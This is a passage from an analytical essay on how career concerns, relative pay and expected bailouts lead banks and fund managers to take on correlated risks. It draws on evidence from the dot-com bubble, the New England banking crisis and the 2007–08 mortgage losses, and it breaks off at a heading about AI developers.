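An overpriced share can also be a tail risk, since its owner may do well for years before the price collapses. Slides by Brunnermeier and Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, cite an estimate that the prices of internet companies in the late 1990s implied earnings growth of about 3,000% in ten years, even on the generous assumption that the companies already had the profit margins of established firms. Clients could see that a fund owned technology shares, so this risk was not hidden in the way that a default guarantee is. But nobody could tell them when prices would fall, and meanwhile the funds that had stayed out looked worse every quarter.

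Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the British firm Phillips & Drew, had warned since the mid-1990s that shares were too expensive, and kept a lot of his clients' money in cash. Pension funds moved their business to other firms, and he left Phillips & Drew at the start of March 2000. The Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology shares, peaked on 10 March and fell by nearly 80% over the next two and a half years.

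Julian Robertson's hedge fund company, Tiger Management, lost 4% in 1998 and 19% in 1999, while technology shares soared. Clients withdrew more than $7 billion. The company's assets fell from over $20 billion at their height in 1998 to about $6 billion when Robertson announced on 30 March 2000 that he was closing his funds. Staying out of technology hurt Tiger, but it had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on shares in an airline.

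Jeremy Grantham's firm GMO also avoided technology shares and lost roughly 40% of its business. Unlike Tiger, it survived, and it grew to several times its former size in the years after the crash.

These cases show that clients can punish a manager for staying out of a boom, even one that is about to end. The cases are not a fair sample, because we remember managers who were proved right soon after they gave up and forget those who stayed out of markets that never crashed. Clients also had no easy way to tell whether their manager was early or simply wrong. Dye had been predicting a crash for about four years, and a manager who is wrong for that long usually has poor judgement.

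In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds were heavily invested in technology shares during the bubble. They might have been expected to bet against it, since they can profit when prices fall and many of their clients are sophisticated. They seem to have been aware of the bubble, because they cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. Stanford GSB (2005) summarised the finding as hedge funds profitably riding the bubble.

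This supports Rajan's claim that few well-informed investors will trade against a trend, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation. Hedge funds that could sell in time had a good reason to own overpriced shares even if no client compared them with their peers. The argument about correlated tail exposure also predicts that the funds would all fail together, but they didn't, because they sold to other investors before prices fell. Clients of the young mutual fund managers whom Greenwood and Nagel studied bore some of the losses.

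### Who can afford to wait

Abstaining benefits only a manager who is still in business when the disaster comes. Rajan wrote that fighting a trend takes a very brave manager with "infinitely patient investors". Warren Buffett nearly had such investors. He also avoided technology shares, and the share price of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, roughly halved between mid-1998 and March 2000. But unlike a fund that has to return clients' money on request, Berkshire is a company whose unhappy shareholders could only sell their shares to someone else. Buffett kept all the capital and his job.

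A manager whose clients can leave needs the wait to be short. If a fifth of the remaining clients leave in each year of poor relative results, about half are left after three years and about a third after five. GMO could survive a wait of that length. The technology bubble was a fairly favourable case, since prices were visibly extreme and the crash came within a few years. The strategy at the start of this section has a slightly better than even chance of going 13 years without a disaster, by which time a manager who avoided it and lost clients at that rate would have about 5% of them left.

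## How copying turns many separate risks into one shared risk

Suppose five firms each have a 2% chance of failing in any one year. If the causes are unrelated, all five will fail in the same year about three times in a billion years. If all five depend on the same thing, such as house prices in one city, they will fail together once in fifty years on average.

| | Five separate risks | One shared risk |
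|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails this year | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails this year | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all five fail this year | 1 in 310 million | 1 in 50 |

A supervisor who checks the firms one at a time finds a 2% risk at each, whether the risks are shared or separate. The firms with the shared risk may even look safer, because they have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without any failures, compared with 36% for the firms with separate risks.

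Five failures at once usually do more than five times the damage of one. Surviving banks can buy a failed bank's loans and lend to its customers, but nobody is left to do this if all the banks fail together. If damage rises with the square of the number of failures, so that five at once are 25 times as bad as one, the shared risk does more than four times as much damage in an average year as five separate ones.

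This matters even if the firms share only part of their risk. If only a tenth of each firm's 2% comes from a common source, all five still fail together about once in 500 years. Removing the other nine-tenths would make each firm much safer but would hardly change the chance that they all fail.

Copying can bring firms to this point one at a time. Each firm that swaps its own risk for an equally large common one makes the failure of all five 50 times more likely, while its chance of failing stays at 2%. The fifth firm's decision raises the chance of a joint failure from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives one reason to expect too much similarity, which is that a bank does not take into account the danger its choice creates for the others.

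### Safer alone, more fragile together

Firms can also become more alike by following the standard advice to diversify. Suppose two banks can make farm loans or shipping loans. In any year, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing 10% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 20%, independently of the other kind. A bank fails if it loses more than 8% of its money.

A bank that makes only one kind of loan fails 10% of the time. A bank that divides its money equally between two kinds can survive a 10% loss on one, because that is only a 5% loss overall. It fails only if both kinds lose money or one loses 20%.

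| | One bank makes farm loans, the other shipping loans | Both banks make half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

Each bank is much safer, but the two now fail together nearly three times as often. With these numbers, society gains only if a joint failure does less than ten times as much damage as a single one.

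Wagner, in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but systemic crises more likely. If those crises bring extra costs, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the best amount may be very low. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, describe the conflict this creates for a regulator, because the assets that make each bank safest do not make the whole system safest.

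The danger comes from banks diversifying in the same way. If there were four kinds of loan and each bank held two that the other did not, each bank would still fail 2.8% of the time, but both would fail together less than 0.1% of the time. A regulator could easily miss the difference. Banks often measure their risk by value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. That figure falls when a bank diversifies, whatever the other banks hold.

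These bankers are not copying anyone or thinking about reputation, so similar portfolios are weak evidence of career concerns. But pay, reputation and the hope of a rescue can also lead firms to the same exposure, and in those cases each firm's choice depends on what the others do.

### Pay that depends on a rival's results

Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes (2018) showed in *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk* that relative performance evaluation can push firms into the same investments even if everyone involved behaves sensibly. In their model, each of two firms has a chief executive who decides how hard to work and how to divide the firm's money between two projects. One project is common to the industry, and its returns at the two firms tend to rise and fall together. The other is specific to the firm, and its return is unrelated to anything else. Both projects have the same average return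 and risk.

The chief executive's pay is

fixed salary + a × own firm's return − b × rival firm's return.

If b is zero, a chief executive who dislikes risk puts half the money in each project, because that makes pay steadiest. If b is above zero, the rival's good luck lowers the chief executive's pay. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.8, and the rival has put half its money in the common project. If that project returns 20 percentage points more than expected, the rival's return rises by 10 points, which reduces the chief executive's pay by the equivalent of 8 points. The chief executive can insure against much of this loss by also investing in the common project, which will probably do well at their own firm when it does well at the rival's.

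The best share to put in the common project is

x = ½ + ½ × ψ × (b ÷ a) × y,

where y is the rival's share and ψ is the correlation between the common project's returns at the two firms. The formula contains y because there is more to insure against when the rival holds more of the common project. Each firm's move into the project therefore strengthens the other's reason to follow.

Suppose ψ is 0.9 and b ÷ a is 0.85. If a chief executive's rival holds 50% in the common project, the chief executive will hold 69% in it. The rival's best reply to 69% is 76%, the best reply to that is 79%, and the two firms settle at about 81% each.

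Shareholders in the model care only about average returns, so they don't mind which project the firm chooses, but they want to keep down the salary of the chief executive, who demands more if pay is unpredictable. With the numbers above, peer comparison reduces the standard deviation of pay by nearly 40% for a given value of a, so shareholders can offer a lower salary. 0.85 is roughly the weight on the rival's return that they would choose. But because both chief executives choose the project that makes their own pay safer, the correlation between the two firms' returns rises from 0.45 to 0.85, and the standard deviation of their combined return, before pay, rises by a third.

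Borrowing makes the effect larger. Without peer comparison, a firm might borrow nothing and put half its money in each project. With peer comparison, if ψ × (b ÷ a) is 0.5 and a stays the same, the chief executive borrows 50 cents for every dollar of shareholders' money and puts all the borrowed money in the common project. This doubles the firm's stake in the common project and leaves its stake in its own project unchanged.

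The two projects need not have exactly the same average return for the result to hold, but a large enough advantage for the firm's own project could outweigh the value of the insurance. Albuquerque and colleagues also found that shareholders who dislike risk would use less peer comparison, but would stop using it entirely only if they disliked risk a great deal. In the model, systemic risk means larger swings in the industry's total return. These swings make extreme losses more likely, but nobody in the model deliberately hides a tail risk from clients.

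The chief executives in this model are responding to a contract, not ignoring private evidence or protecting a reputation. But the reason for comparing them with their peers makes little difference. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that relative pay might exist because it helps employers learn about ability, and managers who dislike risk would still tend to choose the common project.

### Hiding bad loans until everyone admits to them

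Suppose a property developer owes a bank $100 million and cannot pay this year's interest of $8 million. If the bank lends the developer another $8 million to pay it, the original loan looks sound in this year's accounts. The bank will probably lose more in the end, but by then the manager who approved the new loan may have moved on.

Rajan (1994) argued in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* that rational managers with short horizons set lending policies that influence other banks and respond to them. Suppose a manager who admits to bad loans loses 5 points of reputation while other banks report good profits, but only 2 points once others have admitted to losses as well. Covering up the loans means losing 3 points in either case, because the loss may grow and someone may find out. The manager therefore covers up in good times and admits to the bad loans in bad times.

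A bank whose loans failed three years ago may therefore announce its losses in the same quarter as a bank whose loans failed last month. Blame sharing can gather losses that began separately into a single bad year. The sudden change then causes further losses. If every bank stops lending to struggling developers at once, many developers default, and forced sales lower the value of the buildings that secure everyone else's loans. Rajan thought that banks' lending policies could drive long business cycles.

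He found that evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s was consistent with the theory. According to Devenow and Welch, this included banks rushing to set aside money for bad loans once one bank had done so. But the rush shows only when banks admitted their losses. It doesn't explain why so many of them had made the same kind of loan.

Lynn Browne, the research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined New England banks' property lending in 1993. Loans backed by property grew from 17% of the region's commercial bank assets in 1984 to 31% in 1988, while the national share rose from 15% to 21%. Loans for land and construction, which bankers generally considered the riskiest kind of property lending, rose from 3% to over 7% of assets in New England. Her colleague Richard Randall studied 87 failures of New England commercial and savings banks and attributed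 77 of them mainly to excessive lending on construction and non-residential property.

At a 1992 conference in Boston, industry experts disagreed about whether banks had taken on risk in property deliberately. Robert Litan thought they had followed one another like lemmings, and pointed out that healthy banks, which had plenty to lose, had also rushed into property. Peter Aldrich thought the banks had taken the risk deliberately, because they were losing their large corporate borrowers to other lenders and needed higher returns elsewhere.

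Browne found some support for Aldrich's explanation. Across the country, banks that had little capital in 1984 tended to increase their property lending more over the next four years, as expected if they were trying to improve weak finances. But she thought both explanations could be true, and that there could be others. A few banks might have weighed the risks carefully and done well, and others might then have copied them with less care. Banks also had shared reasons to lend more on property. Tax changes in 1981 had made rental property more attractive, and many New England savings banks had recently sold shares to the public and had a lot of new capital to invest.

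The New England case shows that the arithmetic at the start of this section can understate the danger, because it leaves each firm's own risk unchanged when others join in. Lenders there financed so many new offices that vacancies rose and the value of all office buildings fell. Even a careful bank that had lent early could lose money because of later lending by other banks. The case doesn't show whether managers copied other banks to protect their reputations.

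### Failing together in the hope of a rescue

A bank may also choose to take the same risks as other banks because the government is more likely to rescue it if they all fail together. Economists call this collective moral hazard, and it can arise even when bankers don't care about their reputations.

*Too many to fail*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, starts from the regulator's choices after banks fail. If only a few fail, the surviving banks can buy them. If many fail, there may be too few healthy buyers, and the regulator's best option at that point is to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks can foresee this, so they have a reason to take the same risks.

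Banks also have a reason to differ, because a bank that survives while another fails may be able to buy it cheaply. Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing and are rescued only if both fail. They fail together 10% of the time if they take the same risk, but 1% of the time if their risks are unrelated. With unrelated risks, each bank also has a 9% chance of surviving while the other fails. Taking the same risk therefore raises each bank's chance of a rescue by 9 percentage points but removes its 9% chance of buying the other cheaply. A bank gains from similarity if being rescued is worth more to its owners than buying a failed rival.

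Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. This makes sense if a government would rescue a very large bank even when it failed alone, since a small bank can hope for a rescue only when many banks fail together. Regulators can discourage herding by lending money to surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones, a policy described in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*. After a crisis, this works as well as a rescue, but beforehand it gives banks a reason to differ from one another, because it makes survival more valuable.

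The hope of a rescue can also make banks less diversified. *Too correlated to fail* gives an example in which American banks can lend to home buyers only in Florida and New York, and one of the two states will have a high default rate, but nobody knows which. Without rescues, banks would lend roughly half their money in each state.

Suppose banks can lend in Florida or New York. One state will do well and the other badly, with equal odds for each. Loans gain 20 in the good state and lose 10 in the bad one. A bank that lends equally in both gains 5 for certain. A bank that lends only in Florida also gains 5 on average, but half the time it takes the full loss and may fail. If every bank lends only in Florida and the government covers the losses when they all fail, each bank gains either 20 or nothing, which is 10 on average. The government would not cover the losses of a lone bank in New York,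 so that bank does better to join the others in Florida.

In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) studied banks that rely on short-term borrowing. A bank that makes ten-year loans with money it must repay next month can lend more, but it gets into trouble if nobody will renew the borrowing. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. But a cut affects the whole economy, and much of the harm, such as encouraging banks to take the same risk again, is about the same whether two banks need help or twenty. The central bank will therefore cut rates only if enough banks are in trouble.

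Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Suppose that an interest-rate cut does 30 of harm in total and that each troubled bank it saves is worth 4 to society, so the central bank will cut rates only if at least eight banks are in trouble. Suppose also that short-term borrowing earns a bank an extra 2 in a normal year and costs it 10 in a crisis without help, and that a crisis comes one year in five. A bank that borrows short-term then loses 0.4 a year on average if fewer than seven others do the same. Once at least seven others do, it gains 1.6 a year on average because the central bank will cut rates in a crisis, so every remaining bank does better to join them.

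The central bank in the model can't solve the problem by announcing that it will never help, because the banks know that once a large crisis has begun, helping does less harm than refusing. If the banks can also choose how closely their shocks match everyone else's, they choose the closest match available. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite. Money is worth more in bad times, so a firm should prefer investments that do well when the rest of the economy does badly.

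Someone who owned a whole bank and had no board or client to impress would respond to the prospect of a rescue in the same way. A banker who expects a rescue and one who fears being wrong alone may both buy what other banks are buying, so it is hard for an outsider to tell their motives apart.

### Pay gaps and systemic risk

In *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk*, Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao (2025) looked for a link between chief executives' pay and shared risk among American financial firms from 1992 to 2021. They measured the gap between each chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive among firms of similar size in the same industry. A chief executive who earns $5 million when the second-highest-paid earns $20 million could gain $15 million a year by moving to the top of the market, so the gap works like a tournament prize.

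The study's measure of systemic risk, developed by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, estimates roughly how much worse the financial system's extreme losses become when a particular institution is in distress. A pay gap one standard deviation larger was associated with an increase in an institution's contribution to systemic risk equal to 36% of the average contribution, or 49% for still more extreme losses.

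Part of this came from greater risk at individual firms. Firms with larger gaps had share prices that were more volatile and more prone to crashes, and one firm's trouble can spread to others that have lent to it. But Nguyen and colleagues attributed 30 to 50% of the total effect to firms doing similar things. Firms with larger gaps had share prices that moved more strongly with the rest of the industry, earned more from activities other than lending, and had thinner capital cushions.

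Tournaments usually push competitors to make different bets, but these chief executives may have made the same bets as their peers with more borrowed money. If a bank has $10 of capital for every $100 of assets, a 1% fall in its assets wipes out 10% of its capital. If it has $8, the same fall wipes out 12.5%. Its share price will then react more strongly to the industry's ups and downs, even though it owns the same assets. Some of what looks like correlated activity may therefore come from borrowing rather than copying.

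The pay gap measures how much a chief executive could gain by winning, not how much blame they would escape by failing along with others. The findings support the claim that competition among executives increases systemic risk, but they provide little evidence about blame sharing. The association also does not prove that the gap caused the risk, since boards at riskier firms may set pay differently for other reasons.

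### Whether banks copy their peers' risks

Silva (2019), in *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability*, tested for copying more directly, using data on 1,584 commercial banks in the mostly rich countries of the OECD from 1999 to 2014. He measured how far each bank used money it might have to repay at once to make loans it could not quickly sell. A bank that held only business loans and funded them entirely with instant-access deposits would score 1, and a bank that held only cash and had no debts would score −1.

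If a bank's score rises along with its competitors', it may be copying them, they may be copying it, or all of them may be responding to the same news. To distinguish these explanations, Silva used foreign-owned banks. Suppose a Spanish bank owns a subsidiary in Portugal. The subsidiary's policy partly follows its parent's, and Portuguese banks compete with the subsidiary but have little reason to watch the parent. If the parent takes more risk and the Portuguese banks then do too, they have probably copied the subsidiary. The method could still mislead if something affected Spain and Portugal, but not the rest of the sample, and changed the behaviour of the parent and the Portuguese banks at the same time.

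When competitors' scores were one standard deviation higher, a bank's own score was up to 28% higher. An earlier version, in Silva's *Essays on Financial Intermediation* (2018), used a slightly different sample. The average score there was 0.32, and the increase was 0.05 to 0.09, depending on how many banks he counted as competitors. Banks copied their competitors' lending more than their borrowing. The copying was concentrated in riskier banks, which had less capital and less stable profits.

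Silva also reports that banks copied their competitors' moves towards more risk but not their moves towards safety. Where the copying effect was one standard deviation stronger, banks' own default risk was up to 7% higher and systemic risk up to 13% higher. These increases are modest, but they are in the direction the theory predicts, and the larger one was in the risk that banks shared.

### Peer judgement or the hope of a rescue

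Silva lists three possible reasons for the copying: the hope of a joint rescue, pay that depends on relative performance, and learning from other banks. His results are some evidence against learning. Banks that were only trying to learn should have copied their competitors' caution as well as their risk-taking. Small banks would also probably have learned from large ones, which can afford more research, but banks copied others of similar size.

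It is harder to tell whether banks copied each other because they expected a rescue or because of how their managers were paid. Silva compared banks within the same country, where the same authorities would decide on a rescue, but boards also tend to compare their executives with those at local firms of similar size. Riskier banks copied more, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a rescue, but their managers may also have been the most afraid of falling further behind. Silva notes that his method does not rule out motives other than rescue, and suggests that managers' pay may matter too.

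The study of pay gaps is helpful because it starts from a motive unrelated to government rescue. But if lenders expect the government to save the bank, they will charge less for the extra risk a chief executive takes to get a better-paid job. The effect of the pay gap may therefore depend partly on the expectation of a rescue, even if that expectation did not create the gap.

Researchers could separate the motives by comparing banks that are equally likely to be rescued but whose boards put different weight on peers' results. They could also test Albuquerque and colleagues' prediction that executives' pay should become steadier as their industry becomes more volatile, other things being equal. That follows from peer comparison but not from the hope of a rescue. The mutual fund managers whom Chevalier and Ellison studied had little reason to expect a government rescue, so the penalties they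 faced for standing out are clearer evidence about peer judgement. But that study measured careers and not joint losses, while the bank studies measured joint risk in an industry where governments do step in.

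## The mortgage losses of 2007 to 2008: copying or shared error

Two years after Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole, several large banks began to lose billions of dollars on the same kind of American mortgage security. The losses look like the joint disaster that the argument predicts, but the banks would have ended up with the same securities whether they copied one another against their better judgement or honestly made the same mistake. To tell the two apart, we need to know what the bankers believed at the time.

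### How the banks came to hold the same securities

In securitisation, mortgage bankers pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the borrowers' payments in layers, called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the tranches below it have been wiped out. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with tranches from many earlier pools. Rating agencies gave its top layer, the super-senior tranche, their best rating, AAA, and banks considered it almost risk-free.

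Super-senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation of UBS, found that by the end of the boom the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches themselves. UBS held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* reports that UBS had bought more than $20 billion of these from other banks.

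If a super-senior tranche earned 0.1 percentage points more than the bank's borrowing cost, a $50 billion holding would bring in $50 million a year. UBS wrote off $21.7 billion on its super-senior tranches, which is more than 400 years of that income. Its write-downs on American debt totaled about $42.8 billion by mid-2008. Citigroup announced $11 billion of new write-downs in November 2007, and the American government later owned a third of the company, as CNNMoney reported.

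The banks had reasons to buy these securities that did not depend on watching one another. They all relied on the same few rating agencies, and international rules required very little capital against assets with such high ratings. Varma notes in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that UBS first built up a portfolio of American asset-backed securities in 2002 and 2003, after its own risk controllers had downgraded Japan and it had to reduce its holdings of Japanese government bonds.

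### Prince's remark about dancing

The most famous evidence of copying is a remark by Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, to the Financial Times in July 2007. He said that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and he added that Citigroup was still dancing.

Prince was talking about loans to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, not about mortgages. A New York Times report from the following day, reproduced in Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops*, described the remark in that context, so he did not invent the explanation after the crisis.

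Prince gave his reasons in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). Private equity firms had pushed the banks into lending on terms that were bad for the banks. Prince thought no large bank could stop making the loans on its own, and any agreement among the banks to stop would have been illegal. So at a dinner in the summer of 2007, he suggested to Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, that regulators should order the banks to tighten their lending. Paulson recalled the same request in his memoirs.

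A banker who believes that a loan is sound has no reason to ask the authorities to forbid it. The request is good evidence that Prince thought the business unwise and continued with it because other banks were in it, but weaker evidence that he was worried about his reputation. At a public hearing a few weeks after the interview, the commission's vice-chairman compared him to a lemming, according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010). The NZ Herald reported that Prince compared his own position to running a baseball team, because his staff, like players without contracts, could leave for a competitor at any time. A bank owner who answered to nobody would also have worried about losing staff.

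Prince seems to have known little about the securities he lost his job over. He wrote to his board in August 2007 that Citigroup had only limited exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). He told the commission that he had not known about the super-senior holdings, and that nothing about them at the time would have suggested a big loss. As a former chief executive, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but his letter to the board fits his account.

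### UBS and its competitors

In its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008), UBS explained that in 2005 it had identified its bond business as its "biggest competitive gap" (passage reprinted on the blog The Recapitulator, 2008). The business had been slipping down the rankings of banks by revenue. An outside consultant compared UBS with the top three banks in each product and recommended expanding in several areas, including subprime mortgage securities. The review did not cover whether UBS could bear the extra risk.

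UBS decided where to grow partly by comparing itself with its peers, and the comparison did not account for tail risk. UBS later accepted that its growth plans had contributed to its subprime losses, according to Lanka Business Online. The Swiss commission also thought that the pressure to catch up had created a climate in which other things went wrong.

But UBS was trying to catch up with its rivals rather than avoid standing out from them. Some competitors began to reduce their mortgage business in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS kept adding super-senior tranches until the middle of 2007. It behaved rather like a fund manager who is behind at mid-year and borrows to buy more of what the leaders own.

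The people in charge of the business also seem to have thought it was safe. UBS had bought protection against the first 2 to 4% of losses on many of the tranches, and it then treated those tranches as fully hedged. They did not appear in the overall figures that senior managers saw. The managers who ran the business had noticed the housing market weakening, but they were considering a request for higher risk limits to hold more super-senior tranches. The commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it.

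I would not put too much weight on the commission's view that nobody could have foreseen the crisis.

 It was itself a supervisor, and its report concedes that supervisors had missed the danger too.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own homes

If bankers had known that a crash was coming and stayed in the business only to protect their careers, they would at least have tried to protect their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at bankers' personal home purchases and sales.

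"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" compares the home purchases of 400 people on the attendance list of the securitisation industry's main conference in 2006 with those of two other groups. Most of the 400 were middle managers who traded or packaged mortgage securities. One comparison group was 400 analysts at similar financial firms who covered large companies other than homebuilders. The other was 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. No employer or client judges a banker on whether he buys a holiday home, so these purchases should show what the bankers really expected of house prices.

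| | Mortgage-securities managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes bought and moves to costlier homes, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Average price of a home bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Gain or loss from trading homes instead of keeping those owned in 2000, percentage points, to 2010 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

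The mortgage managers did not sell before the crash, and they bought more homes than the analysts and lawyers did. The difference was clearest in 2005, when they made about 7 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjustment for age and for owning several homes. In 2004 and 2005 the gap was wider in Southern California than in New York, although Southern California had a much bigger boom. After similar adjustments, the managers' trading did 2.7 points worse than the analysts', while the difference from the lawyers could have been due to chance.

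Rising bonuses may explain some of the purchases. But people who expected a crash should have treated the bonuses as temporary, and the mortgage managers showed no sign of spending more cautiously relative to income than the others. They also did not borrow a larger share of the price, though doing so would have left more of the risk with the lender.

This is strong evidence that the typical mortgage banker did not see a national housing crash coming and keep quiet. It tells us less about what bankers thought of the securities themselves, because they were not subprime borrowers and could have expected poor borrowers to default while feeling confident about their own neighbourhoods. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, such as by selling homebuilders' shares short. A minority may have known better even if the average banker did not,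 and lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who worked on CDOs called mortgage securities garbage.

### What chief executives lost

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, applied a similar test to bank chief executives. The median executive in their sample had a $36 million stake in the bank, and stakes were typically worth more than ten times the executive's 2006 pay, according to their summary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (2009). The executives did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis, and there is no evidence that they hedged them, so they lost large sums.

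The executives' losses alone don't prove that they were ignorant of the risk. Suppose a chief executive earns $3 million a year and knows that a strategy has a 5% chance each year of wiping out a $36 million stake, an expected loss of $1.8 million a year. If avoiding the strategy adds 20 percentage points to the yearly risk of dismissal, and dismissal costs five years' pay, avoiding it has an expected cost of $3 million a year, so the executive would knowingly stay in. But such an executive would also want to sell shares. These executives didn't, which is better evidence of sincere belief than the size of their losses.

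Chief executives' decisions to keep their shares are not conclusive evidence that they believed in their banks, because selling may alarm investors. Loyalty can also affect whether people sell their employer's shares, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues preferred to study home transactions. Even chief executives who did believe in their banks may have done so because, like Prince, they did not know what the banks owned.

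Fahlenbrach and Stulz also asked whether banks did better when their chief executives had more to lose. They measured this as the dollar change in the executive's wealth when the share price moved by 1%, which is $360,000 for a $36 million stake in ordinary shares. If executives had caused the losses by gambling at their shareholders' expense, the banks whose executives had the most at stake should have done best. They did no better, and there is some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options, or a larger share of pay in cash bonuses, did no worse than other banks.

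That counts against selfish executives as a simple explanation, but not against peer pressure. Shareholders also compare banks with their rivals, so an executive with a large stake may be especially keen to keep up with rivals' profits. Shareholders may also want the bank to gamble if they expect it to be rescued.

Others are less convinced that executive pay was blameless. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, and concluded that pay may well have influenced risk-taking (quoted in Bhagat and Bolton, 2011). An executive's losses in the crash have to be weighed against the money he had already taken out. Someone who collected $10 million a year from bonuses and share sales for six years, and then lost a stake of $36 million, still came out well ahead.

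### Not looking and not listening

Both studies suggest that most of these bankers believed in what they were doing. They don't show why, and concern for reputation may be part of the reason. The second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model copies the first whatever his own signal, so he wouldn't bother to get one if it took any effort. Similarly, a mortgage banker who would have to stay in the business whatever the loan files showed has little reason to spend a month reading them. An outsider who later examined this banker's beliefs would find an honest mistake, even if concern for reputation was why the files went unread.

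The managers' own house purchases suggest that a lack of career incentive to look is probably not the whole explanation. They were about to spend several times their annual income on a home, so they had a private reason to find out where prices were going, and their jobs gave them better information than most people had. They may instead have absorbed the optimism of the people around them. Managers did worse with their own homes if they worked for sellers of mortgage securities rather than buyers, or if they worked at firms whose shares fell most in the crisis. That fits a workplace that discouraged doubt, though optimists may also have chosen to work there. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility of groupthink but say that their tests cannot identify the cause.

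UBS's own researchers published warnings about subprime mortgages in 2007 and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" Meanwhile, the bank's trading teams were asking for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDO tranches could deteriorate suddenly. The committee ordered a review of the bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. None of this shows that anyone kept quiet to protect a career, and even the researchers did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer losses.

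### Who paid afterwards

If shared blame protects careers, the people who made these securities should have suffered little. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, followed the careers of bankers who had worked on securities backed by home loans and compared them with similar employees in other parts of the same banks. The senior mortgage-securities bankers were about as likely as the others to keep their jobs, get promoted and find good positions elsewhere. Even those who had signed deals with high losses, widespread misreporting or lawsuits fared no worse.

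Blame sharing predicts this for the group as a whole, but it does not easily explain why the signers of the worst deals escaped as well. An employer who compared them with their peers should still have held the extra losses against them, and employers apparently did not. Griffin and colleagues think the results instead fit the explanation that senior management had implicitly approved of what the bankers were doing. They found that delayed discipline, small fines and a wish to protect staff during lawsuits probably could not explain the pattern.

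Approval explains why a bank would keep its own people. It does less to explain why other employers would hire them, unless those employers had been in the same business and saw nothing wrong with it. In that case approval is hard to separate from blame sharing, because "everyone was doing it" is both a reason to approve and an excuse. A direct test of blame sharing would compare these bankers with others who had lost as much money alone, but the study compared them with colleagues who had worked on something else.

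The courts were lenient too, but failing together doesn't guarantee leniency. Griffin pointed out in UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) that more than 1,700 bankers were convicted after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American lenders failed, but only one American investment banker went to jail over mortgage securities.

Some bank leaders did lose their jobs. Prince left Citigroup in November 2007, and Marcel Ospel stepped down as chairman of UBS in April 2008, when its write-downs were the largest reported by any bank, according to the Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). A shared disaster did not fully excuse them, as with the chief executives whom Jenter and Kanaan studied. But UBS had lost far more than most of its competitors, so it would have looked bad in any comparison with them. The fate of chief executives of banks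 with about average losses would be more revealing.

It is also hard to explain the contrast between the two levels by what evaluators had learned about ability. The bankers who put the deals together had made the detailed decisions, so evaluators should have learned more from the losses about their skill than about the skill of a chief executive who said he did not know his bank held the securities. Yet the chief executive lost his job, while the deal-makers' careers continued much like their colleagues'. This is easier to understand if the banks thought the deal-makers had done what they were asked to do.

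## Whether frontier AI developers are judged against one another and copy one another

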